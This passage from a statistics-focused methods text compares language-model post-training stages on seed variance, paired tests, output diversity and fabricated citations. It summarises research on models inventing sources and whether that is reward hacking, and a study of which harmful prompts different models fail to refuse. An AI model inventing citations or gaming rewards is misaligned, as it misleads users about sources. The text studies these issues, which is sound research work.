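No single estimate of the spread between repeated training runs fits all these cases. The spread was ten times as large for the 70B Tülu model as for the 8B one, and in *PRIOR* it depended on the starting checkpoint. Most of these figures also include some noise from sampling answers, so they slightly overstate the differences between the models. For the self-distilled model, sampling new answers to 30 competition problems changed the score more than retraining did, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points from sampling.

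Averages over many tasks hide part of the variation. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of systems that combine several models, the average over all benchmarks varied by at most 0.2 points between seeds, but the standard deviation on one mathematics benchmark reached 1.94. *CaveBench* (2026) reports two runs of KTO, a relative of DPO, that scored 47.8 and 50.3 overall. They scored 35.0 and 41.5 on its 200 questions about chains of four events, and both scored 14.5 on chains of six events. A researcher who uses the spread of a published average to estimate the error on a single task will probably underestimate it.

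A standard deviation can also be misleading when runs fall into separate groups. Choi and colleagues trained small classifiers 59 times per recipe, and in one recipe most runs scored about 0.97 while roughly one in five failed badly. The average fell between the two groups, where there were almost no runs. The Greek runs look a little like this, with two scores near 76 and one of 68.7. If one run in five fails, there is about a 50% chance that three runs will all succeed, so three similar scores don't rule out occasional failure.

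Lambert and colleagues released the best of their SFT runs, so the published checkpoints' scores partly reflect luck in training. The released 70B run scored 72.6, 1.1 points above the average of the three seeds.

When nobody has repeated the stage, a researcher can still ask how large the spread would have to be to undo the result. A stage difference $\Delta$ stops being distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level once

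$$\text{SD}_{\text{run}}>\sqrt{(\Delta/1.96)^2-\text{SE}_{\text{test}}^2}.$$

In the study of advice-giving, the share of displaced answers fell by 38.5 points after OLMo 2 was trained with DPO. With 65 scenarios, the test error is about 7.5 points, so for noise to explain the drop, the run-to-run spread would have to exceed 18 points, far more than any in the table. The 3.5-point drop on MATH after DPO in the largest Tülu 3 model is much less secure, because a spread of 1.8 points would be enough to explain it even with no test error.

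### What post-training seeds leave out

All of those experiments started from a fixed base model, which itself came from one training run. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much differences between pretraining runs affect refusal. They used three one-billion-parameter base models for each of 25 pretraining datasets, which they call data recipes. The three models differed only in their pretraining seed. Each base model went through the same SFT and DPO stages twice, once with each of two post-training seeds, giving 150 models.

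The team sampled 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 harmful prompts and recorded how often each model failed to refuse each prompt. For each pair of models, they correlated these rates across prompts and corrected for the noise from sampling only 20 responses per prompt.

| What differs between the two models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Post-training seed | 0.984 |
| Pretraining seed | 0.811 |
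| Pretraining data and seed | 0.779 |

Two models trained from the same base model therefore refuse nearly the same prompts. Repeating pretraining on the same data lowers this agreement almost as much as changing the data does. The order was the same for all 25 data recipes, and the gap between the first two rows also appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters.

The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance across models in average non-refusal over all prompts, the base run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are rough, with 95% intervals of 12–70%, 16–59% and 11–37%, respectively. The post-training seed matters more for this average than the correlations suggest because a correlation ignores any shift that affects all prompts equally. For example, if one model refuses every prompt five percentage points less often than another, their refusal rates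 still correlate perfectly.

The results are partly encouraging for checkpoint comparisons. All checkpoints in a lineage share a base run, so many of that run's peculiarities affect both checkpoints and cancel when their scores are subtracted. This is one reason to compare a DPO checkpoint with its own SFT parent rather than with another team's SFT model. The evidence for this cancellation is indirect, because Chang and colleagues compared models that had finished the same stages rather than a parent and its child. Less may cancel when a stage changes refusal drastically, as SFT often does.

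But the same results suggest that a finding may not hold for another base run, even one with identical data. Estimating a data recipe's average non-refusal from a single model gave a standard error of 3.44 points. Using three base models, with one post-training seed each, reduced the error to 1.99 points. Using three post-training seeds on one base model would reduce it only to about 3 points, if the error divides between base run and post-training seed in the proportions above. Repeating post-training on a single base model can therefore make a finding seem more certain than it is.

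Comparisons of data recipes using one model from each gave the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per recipe. Reusing the published pretraining seed doesn't solve the problem. When one base model was trained again from its own seed on other hardware, the resulting models correlated with the originals at about 0.84, only slightly more than models with a new seed did.

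The evidence is limited to 150 small models that all went through the same post-training recipe. The automatic judge also missed many refusals. It put average non-refusal at 53%, which an audit lowered to 28%, so the comparisons between models are more reliable than the rates themselves. The pattern may still extend beyond refusal, because Chang and colleagues cite work in which cognitive biases also depended more on the base model than on the instruction data.

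### Counting independent units

The number of observations in a study of 12 checkpoints depends on the claim being tested. A practical way to find it is to identify what another team would have to sample anew to retest the claim, then count how many of those the study includes.

| Claim | Independent units |
|---|---|
| This DPO checkpoint refuses more than its parent | Questions |
| This DPO recipe makes this SFT model refuse more | Training runs |
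| This recipe has the same effect on other models | Base models |
| DPO makes models refuse more | Independently designed recipes |

The 13 OLMo 3 7B checkpoints count as one base model, no matter how many answers they generate. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* uses 12 checkpoints from three lineages, which span two base-model families and one post-training developer, Ai2.

*Coopshift* shows how to do the counting properly. Its 21 checkpoints played 200-round games under 84 sets of payoffs. The study first averages everything within a lineage, then takes the stage differences there, so each of the seven lineages contributes one number. One result concerns how much cooperation falls when players can see the last forty rounds instead of the last two. The fall was 6.93 points larger after SFT than in the base model, with a standard deviation of 7.30 across lineages. The 95% interval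 is

$$-6.93\pm 2.45\times\frac{7.30}{\sqrt7},$$

or about −13.7 to −0.2, where 2.45 is the multiplier for seven values from the $t$ distribution. The further fall of 2.82 points from SFT to the last stage has an interval from about −6.9 to +1.2. Treating each game as an independent observation would have made both intervals much narrower, with no more evidence about other lineages.

The last stage increased the fall in six of the seven lineages. This is weak evidence of a consistent effect, because a split at least that lopsided would occur one time in eight if each direction were a coin toss. With five lineages, even unanimous agreement would occur by chance 6% of the time, so a count of directions can't reach the 5% level with fewer than six lineages.

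The seven lineages also come from only five post-training teams, since Ai2 and Hugging Face each post-trained two of the seven base models. The recipes therefore aren't all independent, and five is the safer count for a claim about supervised fine-tuning in general.

### Paired tests on shared questions

For claims about particular checkpoints, the easiest way to gain precision is to compare their answers question by question, for example when two checkpoints have answered the same 1,000 questions.

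| | DPO right | DPO wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SFT right | 550 | 50 |
| SFT wrong | 80 | 320 |

The score rises from 60% to 63%. If a researcher treats the two scores as separate samples, the standard error of the gain is 2.2 points and the gain could easily be chance. But 870 questions had the same outcome both times and carry no information about the direction of the change. With $b$ questions gained and $c$ lost, the paired standard error is

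$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}},$$

which gives 1.1 points. McNemar's test, the standard test for such tables, asks how often 130 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 80 to 50, and the answer is about one time in a hundred. It works for any yes-or-no outcome, including whether a model shows instrumental behaviour, such as acquiring resources in order to reach some other goal.

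If each checkpoint answers every question several times, the researcher can average its scores on each question and then take the differences between checkpoints. Wang estimates the gain on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The smallest detectable difference between two models is about 11 points with separate samples, about 8 with pairing, and between 2 and 4 with pairing and averaged scores. Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the gain may be different for refusal or honesty. For three or more checkpoints, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends repeated-measures analysis of variance, which reduces to the paired test when there are only two.

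Questions can also depend on one another, as when a benchmark includes ten translations of one problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) handles this with clustered standard errors, which treat a group of questions as a single observation if their scores always move together and as separate observations if they are unrelated. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the usual formulas, which assume that averages follow a normal distribution, are unreliable for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. Exact tests such as McNemar's are a better choice for benchmarks that small.

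A paired test can be very sensitive and still not account for variation between training runs. *Rethinking Speech Foundation Model Fine-tuning* (2026) used the exact McNemar test to find, for each task, the group of speech models that were statistically as good as the best. Changing only the seed sometimes moved a configuration into or out of that group.

### Few families and many tests

A mixed model can use every lineage without pretending that related ones are independent. For the stage difference in lineage $\ell$, which belongs to family $f$, it takes the form

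$$\Delta_\ell=\mu+u_f+v_\ell+e_\ell,$$

where $\mu$ is the general effect, $u_f$ is what the lineages in a family share, $v_\ell$ is particular to one lineage and $e_\ell$ is test error. Linguists have the same problem, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes models for them with one component per language family and another per language.

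Studies of alignment stages may have only two or three model families. With two, the estimated spread between families comes from a single difference, and its 95% interval runs from about half the estimate to more than thirty times it. The software may also estimate the spread as zero and then treat related lineages as independent. It is more honest to show every lineage's result and restrict the claim to those families. A researcher who wants an interval can average within each family and use the $t$ distribution. Its multiplier is 3.2 for four families and 12.7 for two, which usually makes the interval too wide to be of much use.

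Testing many tasks at every stage produces false positives even when the error estimates are correct. Three stage differences on 15 tasks make 45 tests. If no stage had any effect, testing at the 5% level would still produce about two significant results on average, and with independent tests the chance of at least one would be 90%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, here to about 0.001. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and detects somewhat more real effects. It tests the smallest p-value at 0.05/45, the next at 0.05/44 and so on, and stops at the first result that is not significant.

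Both methods remain valid when the tests depend on one another. The differences for neighbouring stages are dependent because they share a checkpoint's score, so an apparent rise at SFT and fall at DPO may both come from a single error in the SFT checkpoint's score.

Corrections for multiple comparisons account only for the sources of error included in the p-values. A paired test on thousands of questions can give a p-value small enough to remain significant after any such correction, even if the effect would disappear with another training seed. Researchers can also reduce the number of tests by choosing one or two main comparisons before they see the scores and treating the rest as hypotheses to test on another lineage.

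## Worked example: loss of output diversity across stages

Post-training makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. Given the same story prompt sixteen times, a base model will produce quite different plots, while the assistant built from it tends to write versions of one plot. Researchers disagree about which alignment stage is responsible. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier studies that attributed the loss of diversity to DPO in storytelling, SFT in mathematical reasoning and the reward-based step in other creative tasks. They then tracked diversity through the branches of OLMo 3, and their results show how much the stage responsible depends on the lineage.

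### The OLMo 3 study

Karouzos and colleagues gave 13 OLMo 3 7B checkpoints 15 tasks, which cover summaries, code, mathematics, instructions, stories and contested questions. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt, with 500 prompts for most tasks, and removed any reasoning before comparing the answers. For semantic diversity, they turned each answer into an embedding $e_i$ and averaged the distance over all pairs of the $K=16$ answers:

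$$D=1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j).$$

Zero means all 16 answers have the same embedding. Three other measures cover wording, logic and the effective number of different answers. The table shows their results averaged across tasks.

| Measure | What it captures | Base | Final Think | Final Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT distance ($D$) | Differences in meaning | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
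| Vendi score | Effective number of different answers out of 16 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| NLI diversity | 0 if answers imply one another, 1 if they are neutral, more if they conflict | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| EAD | Distinct words and phrases, adjusted for length | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The first two measures use the same embeddings, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. On story prompts, EAD rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while semantic distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The final model's stories were more alike in meaning but more varied in wording. Part of the rise in EAD may come from the base model repeating itself within an answer, which lowers its score because EAD pools the phrases of all 16 answers and counts a repeated phrase once.

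The stage results use semantic distance, with the base model's diversity set at 100% and averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Branch | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (SFT measured from the base model) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (average of six models) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Every checkpoint ran at temperature 0.6, although Ai2 recommends 1.0 for the base model. At its recommended settings, the base model's semantic diversity would have been 0.37 instead of 0.32, so the lower temperature can't explain the large drops and makes them look slightly smaller.

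The small changes at RLVR are less certain. Each branch had one RLVR run, and a change of four or five points could disappear with another seed. In Think, diversity rose or held steady on most tasks, but this agreement doesn't rule out a seed effect because all 15 tasks test the same two checkpoints.

In the RL-Zero models, reinforcement learning without earlier SFT or DPO seems to have reduced diversity only slightly, but this may be partly because training changed the models so little. They improved much less than Instruct and Think, solving 50 to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A judge model chose their stories over the base model's only about half the time. The type of reward also made some difference to diversity. The model that Ai2 rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity,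 and the first of the two models rewarded for working code kept 88%.

### Instruct-SFT measured from its parent

Ai2 trained Instruct-SFT from Think-SFT, so the 38-point loss in the table for Instruct-SFT doesn't measure the effect of a single stage. Think-SFT kept 38% of the base model's diversity and Instruct-SFT had 62%, so the second SFT stage added about 24 points. Karouzos and colleagues don't report the 24-point figure, which is calculated here from their averages.

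| Stage in the Instruct lineage | Change in points | Diversity afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Base to Think-SFT | −62 | 38% |
| Think-SFT to Instruct-SFT | +24 | 62% |
| Instruct-SFT to Instruct-DPO | −23 | 39% |
| Instruct-DPO to final Instruct | −5 | 34% |

The sign of the measured effect also changes on most individual tasks. Instruct-SFT's outputs are less diverse than the base model's on all 15 tasks but more diverse than Think-SFT's on 13 of them. The two exceptions are IFEval and WildBench, a set of requests from real users. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the stage appears to reduce diversity by 8 points when compared with the base model, but increases it by 58 when compared with the true parent, Think-SFT.

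Karouzos and colleagues know about the shared ancestor and report that Instruct-SFT recovered a median of 40% of the diversity that Think-SFT had lost. But their stage averages still subtract the base score, so they show Instruct losing more diversity at SFT than at DPO (38 points against 23), which contradicts the paper's claim that Instruct loses most of its diversity at DPO. Measuring Instruct-SFT against its true parent, Think-SFT, removes the contradiction, because DPO then causes the largest drop of the three Instruct stages. The largest drop in the whole lineage occurred earlier, when Ai2 trained Think-SFT.

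DPO removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had little diversity left to lose. That explains part of the gap in points, but DPO also removed a larger share of the remaining diversity, about 37% in Instruct and 10% in Think. To explain this, they argue that if a model's answers are already alike, the preferred and rejected answers are both close to what it would say anyway, so DPO changes the model little. However, the two DPO datasets also differ, and comparing the released checkpoints can't separate the effect of the data from that of the starting point.

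Both branches end with similar diversity, which Karouzos and colleagues interpret as a floor that does not depend on the data. Two branches are weak evidence for a floor, especially since both descend from Think-SFT.

### Testing Think without its reasoning

Think writes out its reasoning before it answers and Instruct does not, so this difference in format could itself make Think's answers more uniform. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues kept Think's weights the same but inserted an empty reasoning block at the start of each answer, which made the model answer directly.

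They report that diversity did not recover on any task at any stage. Their detailed results agree for most tasks but not for summaries.

| Tasks | Final Think, with reasoning | Final Think, reasoning suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| XSum (one-sentence news summaries) | 0.092 | 0.167 |
| Average of the other 12 | 0.118 | 0.118 |

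On TL;DR, suppressing the reasoning raised diversity from 46% to 92% of the base model's level. Much of the increase may be unwanted variety, since the summaries also got worse. A judge model preferred Think's TL;DR summaries to the reference summaries 38% of the time with reasoning and 13% without it. On CNN/DailyMail, the rate fell from 98% to 50%. Still, "no recovery" overstates the results on these three tasks.

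For the other 12, the result is good evidence that written reasoning isn't necessary for Think's answers to be alike. Karouzos and colleagues go further and conclude that output format no longer confounds the comparison between Think and Instruct, but the test rules out only the format at the time of answering. Think-SFT also learned from examples that contained long reasoning, and an empty block at test time doesn't undo that training's effect on the weights.

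### Separating errors from narrowing

Some of the base model's variety consists of mistakes. The correct answer to the ticket problem, for example, is 49 francs. If a base model answers 49 in half of its attempts and 70, 42 or 56 in the rest, training that removes the wrong answers will lower its measured diversity, but that loss is harmless. A loss of diversity is more worrying if the model used to reach 49 in several ways and now always uses the same one.

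Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on tasks with checkable answers by measuring diversity once over all 16 answers ($D_a$) and once over the correct ones ($D_c$). The share of the drop that remains among correct answers is then

$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}}-D_c^{\text{final}}}{D_a^{\text{base}}-D_a^{\text{final}}}.$$

Applying this to their averages for the final Instruct model gives the last column below. MBPP, like HumanEval, is a set of short programming problems.

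| Task | All answers, base → final | Correct answers, base → final | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Nearly all of the diversity loss on IFEval is narrowing among answers that were already acceptable, while on HumanEval nearly all of it comes from removing programs that did not work. The published shares for narrowing are similar to those calculated from the averages on three of the four tasks: 83% for IFEval, 57 to 64% for mathematics and under 10% for HumanEval. Karouzos and colleagues may have swapped the two components for MBPP, because the 38% they report is the share that the averages would assign to removed errors.

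The split also has a weakness, because a prompt counts towards $D_c$ only if the model answered it correctly at least twice. The base model therefore contributes fewer prompts than the final model, and probably easier ones. This matters most on HumanEval, where the base model passed 18% of its attempts in this analysis and 1.6% in another of the paper's tables.

Diversity among correct answers is useful in practice because people often sample several answers and keep the most common one. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4. Think had little room to improve, so a fairer comparison uses two models of equal accuracy. Think, when run without reasoning, and the RL-Zero model for mathematics both solved about 49% of the algebra problems on the first attempt. The RL-Zero model had about twice the diversity among its correct answers, and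 voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think.

### Did the training data cause the loss?

Karouzos and colleagues word their main conclusion in two ways. In some places, they write that the stage at which diversity collapses "co-varies with data composition", which describes the released checkpoints. In others, they write that the collapse is "determined during training by data composition", which is a causal claim. They call their setting controlled, but they did not train any model or vary any data.

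Their case for the data explanation is still worth taking seriously. Ai2's SFT data for Think came from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the data for Instruct came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. If the training examples resemble one another, a model that learns them well will give similar answers. The suppressed-reasoning test also removes one competing explanation on most tasks. The paper reports that Think-SFT lost more diversity than Instruct-SFT on every task, which would suggest a general effect of narrow data, but its detailed results show this on only 13 of the 15 tasks.

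The corrected stage difference supports their argument in one respect. In the same lineage, one SFT stage removed 62 points of diversity and the next restored 24, so we can't infer even the direction of the change from the algorithm's name.

But those two stages also had different starting points. The first started from a base model with all of its diversity, and the second from a model that had lost most of it and had room to recover. The Instruct data also left out reasoning traces and added examples of calling software functions, so the number of teachers was not the only change in the data. An Instruct-SFT model trained directly from the base model, like the one Ai2 made during development, would at least separate the effect of the data from that of the starting point. Until someone measures the diversity of such a model, the evidence supports only the wording "co-varies".

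Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value diversity to draw SFT data from many models. The advice is plausible, but results from the finished models give it little support. Instruct had broader SFT data than Think but ended with slightly less diversity, at 34% of the base model's level.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about SFT data in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* because they trained models themselves, varying the number of SFT examples, the length of training and other settings. They sampled stories from these models and had a language model label each story's location, genre and six other attributes. Models trained on more examples wrote less varied stories, as did models that fitted the SFT data more closely. These results support the mechanism Karouzos and colleagues propose, though the experiments didn't test whether more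 teachers would help.

Springer and colleagues also reduced the loss of diversity by changing the training method. They added short descriptions of topic and content to the pretraining documents and SFT examples. During SFT, the model learned to write an answer that fits a description, but the training loss excluded the description itself, so the model kept the wide range of topics it had learned in pretraining. At 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between the ordinary SFT model and the base model. The effect of a narrow dataset therefore depends on how developers train on it, which is another reason not to treat data as the sole cause.

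### OLMo 2 at two sizes

*Beyond Surface Alignment* measures diversity by the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next steps as a model writes. For an answer $Y$ of $N$ tokens to a prompt $x$, it is

$$B=\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{N}H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)\right),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, or total uncertainty, of the answer. A model that always chose among four equally likely tokens would have a branching factor of 4. One that always knew its next token would have a branching factor of 1.

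On a story-writing task, SFT cut the branching factor of OLMo 2 7B by 42.3% and DPO cut it by 20.5%. In the 13B model, DPO had the larger effect, with a drop of 25.6% compared with 14.9% at SFT. Which stage appears to reduce diversity more therefore depends on which model is tested. The comparison covers only one lineage at each size and a single task, so the reversal could come from model size, differences in the recipe or ordinary variation between training runs.

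A different measure gives the same order for the 7B model. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) sampled ten answers to each prompt and gave them to a separate base model in random order. They measured how unlikely the last answer was under that model, given the other nine, and multiplied the result by a coherence score so that gibberish would not count as diversity.

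| Prompts | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| NoveltyBench | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

Output diversity drops most at SFT on both sets of prompts. Khoriaty and colleagues preregistered their predictions for SFT and DPO and describe both drops as significant, but their table lists a p-value of 1.0 for the DPO drop on AlpacaEval. This is almost certainly a mistake in the table, because the average drop was 0.675 standard deviations over 150 prompts, which would normally give a very small p-value.

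Both studies of OLMo 2 used the chat template for the post-trained checkpoints but not for the base model. Part of the SFT drop may therefore come from the template, and the effects of the two stages at 7B could be closer in size than measured.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* also includes a lineage from outside Ai2, released by the open post-training project RLHFlow. Its checkpoints were made with several methods, including PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that usually relies on a learned reward model. On the same story task, the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 at SFT. It was 2.17 after DPO and 2.19 after PPO, so the two methods reduced it by about the same amount, and by far less than SFT had. A third method, iterative DPO, preserved more of the diversity.

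The dissertation suggests that iterative DPO does this by repeatedly collecting preferences on the updated model's own answers, which may expose the model to options that a fixed dataset would miss. It contrasts this with DPO and PPO, which it calls offline methods. But PPO also normally trains on fresh answers from the current model, and it reduced output diversity as much as ordinary DPO did, so fresh answers alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

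### Random numbers and the wording of the prompt

A model's answers can vary when someone repeats a prompt or rewords it. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* measures variation from rewording with 15 random-choice tasks, such as picking a digit or rolling a die. The researchers paired each task with 100 different openings to the answer, such as "*drum roll* Your lucky number is:" and "According to my calculations, the number is". For each opening, they collected 2,000 valid answers from each checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B and Tülu 3 8B, which gave 100 distributions per task and checkpoint.

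In the base models, the favourite number depended heavily on the opening. One might favour 7 and another 1. After SFT, all the openings led to nearly the same distribution, and this distribution closely resembled one that the base model had already produced for some opening. The study calls it the seed, and compares how far the SFT and base distributions lie from it:

$$r_d=\frac{\max_{i}\,\text{MSE}(x_{\text{seed}},x_i^{\text{SFT}})}{\max_{j}\,\text{MSE}(x_{\text{seed}},x_j^{\text{base}})},$$

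where MSE is the mean squared difference between two distributions. A low value means that SFT brought every opening close to the seed, and the value fell sharply at SFT in both model families. The researchers chose the seed by searching 100 base distributions for the one closest to the SFT results, so some resemblance was bound to appear. The disappearance of the differences between openings doesn't depend on that search and is the firmer finding.

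DPO and RLVR then concentrated the answers further, mostly on numbers that were already popular. The comparison tracked the seed's most likely numbers, which together held 90% of its probability. By the final checkpoint, the probability of these numbers had risen to 1.43 times the base level in OLMo 2 and 1.28 times in Tülu 3.

The clearest exception was the request for a random number from 1 to 500. SFT still brought the openings closer together, but later stages did not concentrate probability on the seed's most likely answers. The estimates are sparse because 2,000 answers are spread over 500 numbers, and the study proposes a measure that treats neighbouring numbers as similar. It also tested open-ended requests, such as naming a random colour, for which it could not find a seed in the base model. Using the average SFT distribution in place of the seed, it again found more concentration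 after DPO and RLVR.

These results show that studies can also disagree about which stage is responsible because they measure different kinds of diversity. SFT can remove most of the variation between prompts, while later stages narrow the answers to each prompt. Similarity between models is a third measure. In the comparison by Qiu and colleagues, the answers of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 became much more similar to each other at DPO.

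The study of random choices also reports that a seed from one family's base model predicts how SFT will shift the other family's choices. It treats this as evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on a particular training recipe and describes the two pipelines as completely independent, but Ai2 trained OLMo 2 7B on the Tülu 3 SFT data. Two base models fine-tuned on the same conversations could easily come to favour the same numbers, so a fairer test would use a family with different SFT data.

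## Worked example: fabricated citations across stages

Language models often cite papers or court cases that don't exist. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, published by Zain Naboulsi in November 2026, asks whether post-training makes models invent citations because invented ones earn reward. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Here the stand-in would be an answer that looks well sourced. A rater can see that at a glance, but has to search to confirm that the sources exist. The rival explanation is that the model lacks the ability to recall a source, so it writes the most plausible substitute.

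### Questions, prompts and checkpoints

The test has 900 questions, 100 for each combination of three domains (US federal case law, scientific papers and medicine) and three types.

| Question type | What exists | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Known-real | A widely cited work | The citation |
| Obscure-but-real | A work cited 2 to 49 times | The citation, or an admission of not knowing it |
| Unanswerable | No such work | An admission of not knowing one |

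A model is unlikely to recall a source for either of the last two types of question. Naboulsi therefore expected models to behave similarly on both if limited ability were the only cause. If the reward account were correct, Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply on the obscure-but-real questions.

Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts. One contained only the question. The others added a request for at least two academic citations, a note that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation, or a request for at least three detailed paragraphs that made no mention of sources.

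The twelve checkpoints are the base, SFT, DPO and final versions of Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B. These three lineages cover only two base-model families and two closely related recipes. An answer counts as fabricating if it contains at least one invented citation. An answer without citations therefore counts as not fabricating, which matters a great deal for the base models.

### Pre-registering a test of public checkpoints

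Naboulsi registered the hypotheses, statistical models and exclusion rules in May 2026, before querying any model. Some of these plans changed later, and the paper lists 14 amendments, each with the evidence available when it was written.

| Decision | Rule set in advance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Test 23 | Tested 12, then three more |
| Main stage prediction | Steepest rise on obscure-but-real questions | Not found |
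| Citations that databases confirm | Accept them unless more than 8% prove wrong | 8 of 20 were wrong, so a judge model rechecked 6,852 |
| Citation request compared with length request | Interpretations for a positive difference and for none | A rule for a negative difference added before the results |

The last row shows how a registration can fail to constrain its author. A pilot on another model had suggested that asking for length might matter more than asking for citations, a case the plan didn't cover. Under the first draft of the amendment, every possible result would have been compatible with the thesis. The final version, revised after review, counted a clearly negative difference as evidence against the thesis.

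Reporting the registered analysis beside the actual one lets readers see whether a change mattered. *IatroBench* (2026), a pre-registered test of what models leave out of medical answers, does this in a table. One entry shows that the analysis scored a model's empty outputs, which the registration had excluded. Under the registered rule, five of the six models pass the relevant test.

Public checkpoints also limit what registration can prevent, because anyone could have tried prompts on Tülu 3 long before May 2026 and registered the ones that worked. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose registering a study for the next suitable model to be released (*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*). They took prompts and settings that had produced a false finding on one model and tried them on the next release, where the false finding disappeared in about 73% of cases.

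For checkpoint comparisons, this would mean waiting for the release of a new lineage with all its stages. Such releases are rare, but Apertus 1.5 appeared in October 2026, five months after Naboulsi registered the study. It would have allowed a test on models that didn't exist at registration and came from a different developer.

### Most of the rise comes at SFT

On obscure-but-real questions, the statistical model estimates a fabrication rate of 4.8% for base checkpoints and 56.7% for final ones. It assumes that the log-odds of fabrication rise by the same amount at every stage, but the observed rates over all questions and prompts do not follow this pattern.

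| Lineage | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 3.3% | 34.1% | 49.4% | 48.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 9.4% | 35.6% | 51.1% | 52.8% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 9.0% | 28.5% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

A second analysis estimated a separate effect for each stage and reported it as an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of fabricating divided by the chance of not fabricating. Compared with base, they were 10.0 times as high after SFT, 17.1 times after DPO and 17.0 times at the final stage, so the last stage added essentially nothing. SFT had the larger effect, but DPO still added 12 to 16 points in each lineage.

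The study did not find the extra rise on obscure-but-real questions. With each stage, the odds of fabrication grew by a factor 1.09 times as large on these questions as on the known-real ones (95% interval 0.98 to 1.21). But with 12 checkpoints instead of 23, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size it had registered.

This null result is only limited evidence against the reward account. A reward for the number of citations would favor citations equally on all three types of question, so it could produce a broad rise like the one Naboulsi found. The prediction also assumed that training would teach models to fabricate selectively.

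### The base models hardly cite anything

Only 5.3% of the OLMo 2 base model's answers cited a source, compared with 76.3% for the final model. An answer with no citations can't contain a fabricated one, so the base model's 3.3% fabrication rate is low partly because it rarely cited anything. Every checkpoint received the same prompt without worked examples, and base models often repeated it, so their low score is poor evidence of caution.

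The published counts can also be used to calculate what share of the answers with citations contain fabricated ones. The figures below leave out answers whose citations were all unverifiable.

| Lineage | Answers that cite, base → final | Fabricating share: base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 5% → 76% | 64% | 62% | 65% | 64% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 21% → 80% | 44% | 58% | 64% | 66% |
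| Tülu 3 70B | 19% → 84% | 49% | 43% | 48% | 48% |

In OLMo 2 and the larger Tülu 3 model, the whole increase in fabrication comes from citing more often. When these models cited something, they were about as likely to invent a source after post-training as before. Tülu 3 8B cited more often and also became more likely to invent a source when it did. If that likelihood had stayed at 44%, overall fabrication would have reached about 35% instead of 53%.

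The original result still matters because people who use the final models encounter far more invented sources, whatever the reason. The few base-model answers that cite sources may also come from an unusual selection of questions and prompts. But given the table, it is hard to conclude that post-training generally made models less truthful about their sources, since much of what it changed was whether they offered sources at all.

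### Changing the prompt and keeping the weights

The stage comparison can't separate the effects of the many things that changed in training. The prompt experiment avoids this problem by giving the same checkpoint the same questions with different instructions. The table gives modelled fabrication rates for the three base checkpoints and the nine post-trained ones.

| Checkpoints | Question alone | Citations requested | Change |
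|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The difference between the two changes is the interaction:

$$39.5-(-8.3)=47.8\text{ points}.$$

It was similar in all three domains, at 48.5 points for scientific papers, 48.9 for medicine and 42.5 for law. The fall in the base models should be interpreted as cautiously as their low starting rate, because these models mostly stopped citing when asked for citations.

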